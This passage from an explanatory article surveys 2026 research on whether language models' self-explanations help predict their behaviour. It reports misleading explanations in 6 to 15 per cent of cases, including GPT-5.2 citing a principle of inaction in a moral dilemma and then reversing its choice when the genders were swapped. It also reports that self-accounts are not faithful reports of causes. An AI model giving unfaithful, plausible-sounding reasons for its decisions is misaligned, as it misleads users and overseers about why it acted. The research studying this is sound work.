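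Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a share of the largest possible improvement:

> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers get 80 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 85 with them, the explanations have removed 5 of the 20 errors, a gain of 25 per cent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time. Except in the moral dilemmas, the related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 11 to 37 per cent.

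Mayne and colleagues found that in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after it. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent on average, and highest on diabetes, at 43 per cent.

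The kind of explanation makes a large difference. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages and three small, older models. GPT-5 mini predicted the models' answers with and without these explanations:

| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The most important sentence, according to a separate importance method | 10 to 17 |
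| The most important words, according to the same method | −1 to 1 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |

Using a language model to reword the importance results more fluently added little. A single word probably gives too little context, while a chain of thought may show how the model treats a class of questions, such as those the passage doesn't answer.

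### Do people predict better too?

Language models made the predictions in both of these experiments. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the task to 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
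| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while confidence rose by more than a point. Language models making the same kind of predictions improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on their strength, and agreed with the people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that Ana would understand the decision better.

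The participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One participant predicted correctly before seeing the explanation, then read its comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous, and changed to a wrong prediction.

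### Plausible stories or evidence about the model?

Some researchers regard these explanations mainly as plausible stories. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found the explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model. Others think an incomplete explanation is worth having if it improves predictions. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, and Harry Mayne led research on both sides of it. His 2025 paper required an exact threshold and called self-generated counterfactuals ineffective at best. His 2026 paper measured whether explanations help on average and argued against discarding them.

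In the 2026 experiment, Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave larger gains in all five model families, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. About nine-tenths of the benefit thus came from information that another model could also supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

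Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on its own behaviour and on the other's, and it predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The small advantage in the Mayne experiment may exist only in some models or some tasks. Neither result supports treating a model's account of itself as a direct report of what caused its answer.

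Training could still make such accounts more useful. In the same research, models trained on the results of real edits became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, even for kinds of prompts not seen in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific counterfactuals were often wrong.

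Karvonen and colleagues obtained their training data by having another language model propose possible causes and test them by editing the prompt, rather than by asking the models for reasons. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 runs, so the names had caused most of the errors. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars, which a bank could afford for any applicant who disputes a refusal. Ana could not run one herself unless the bank gave her access to the model.
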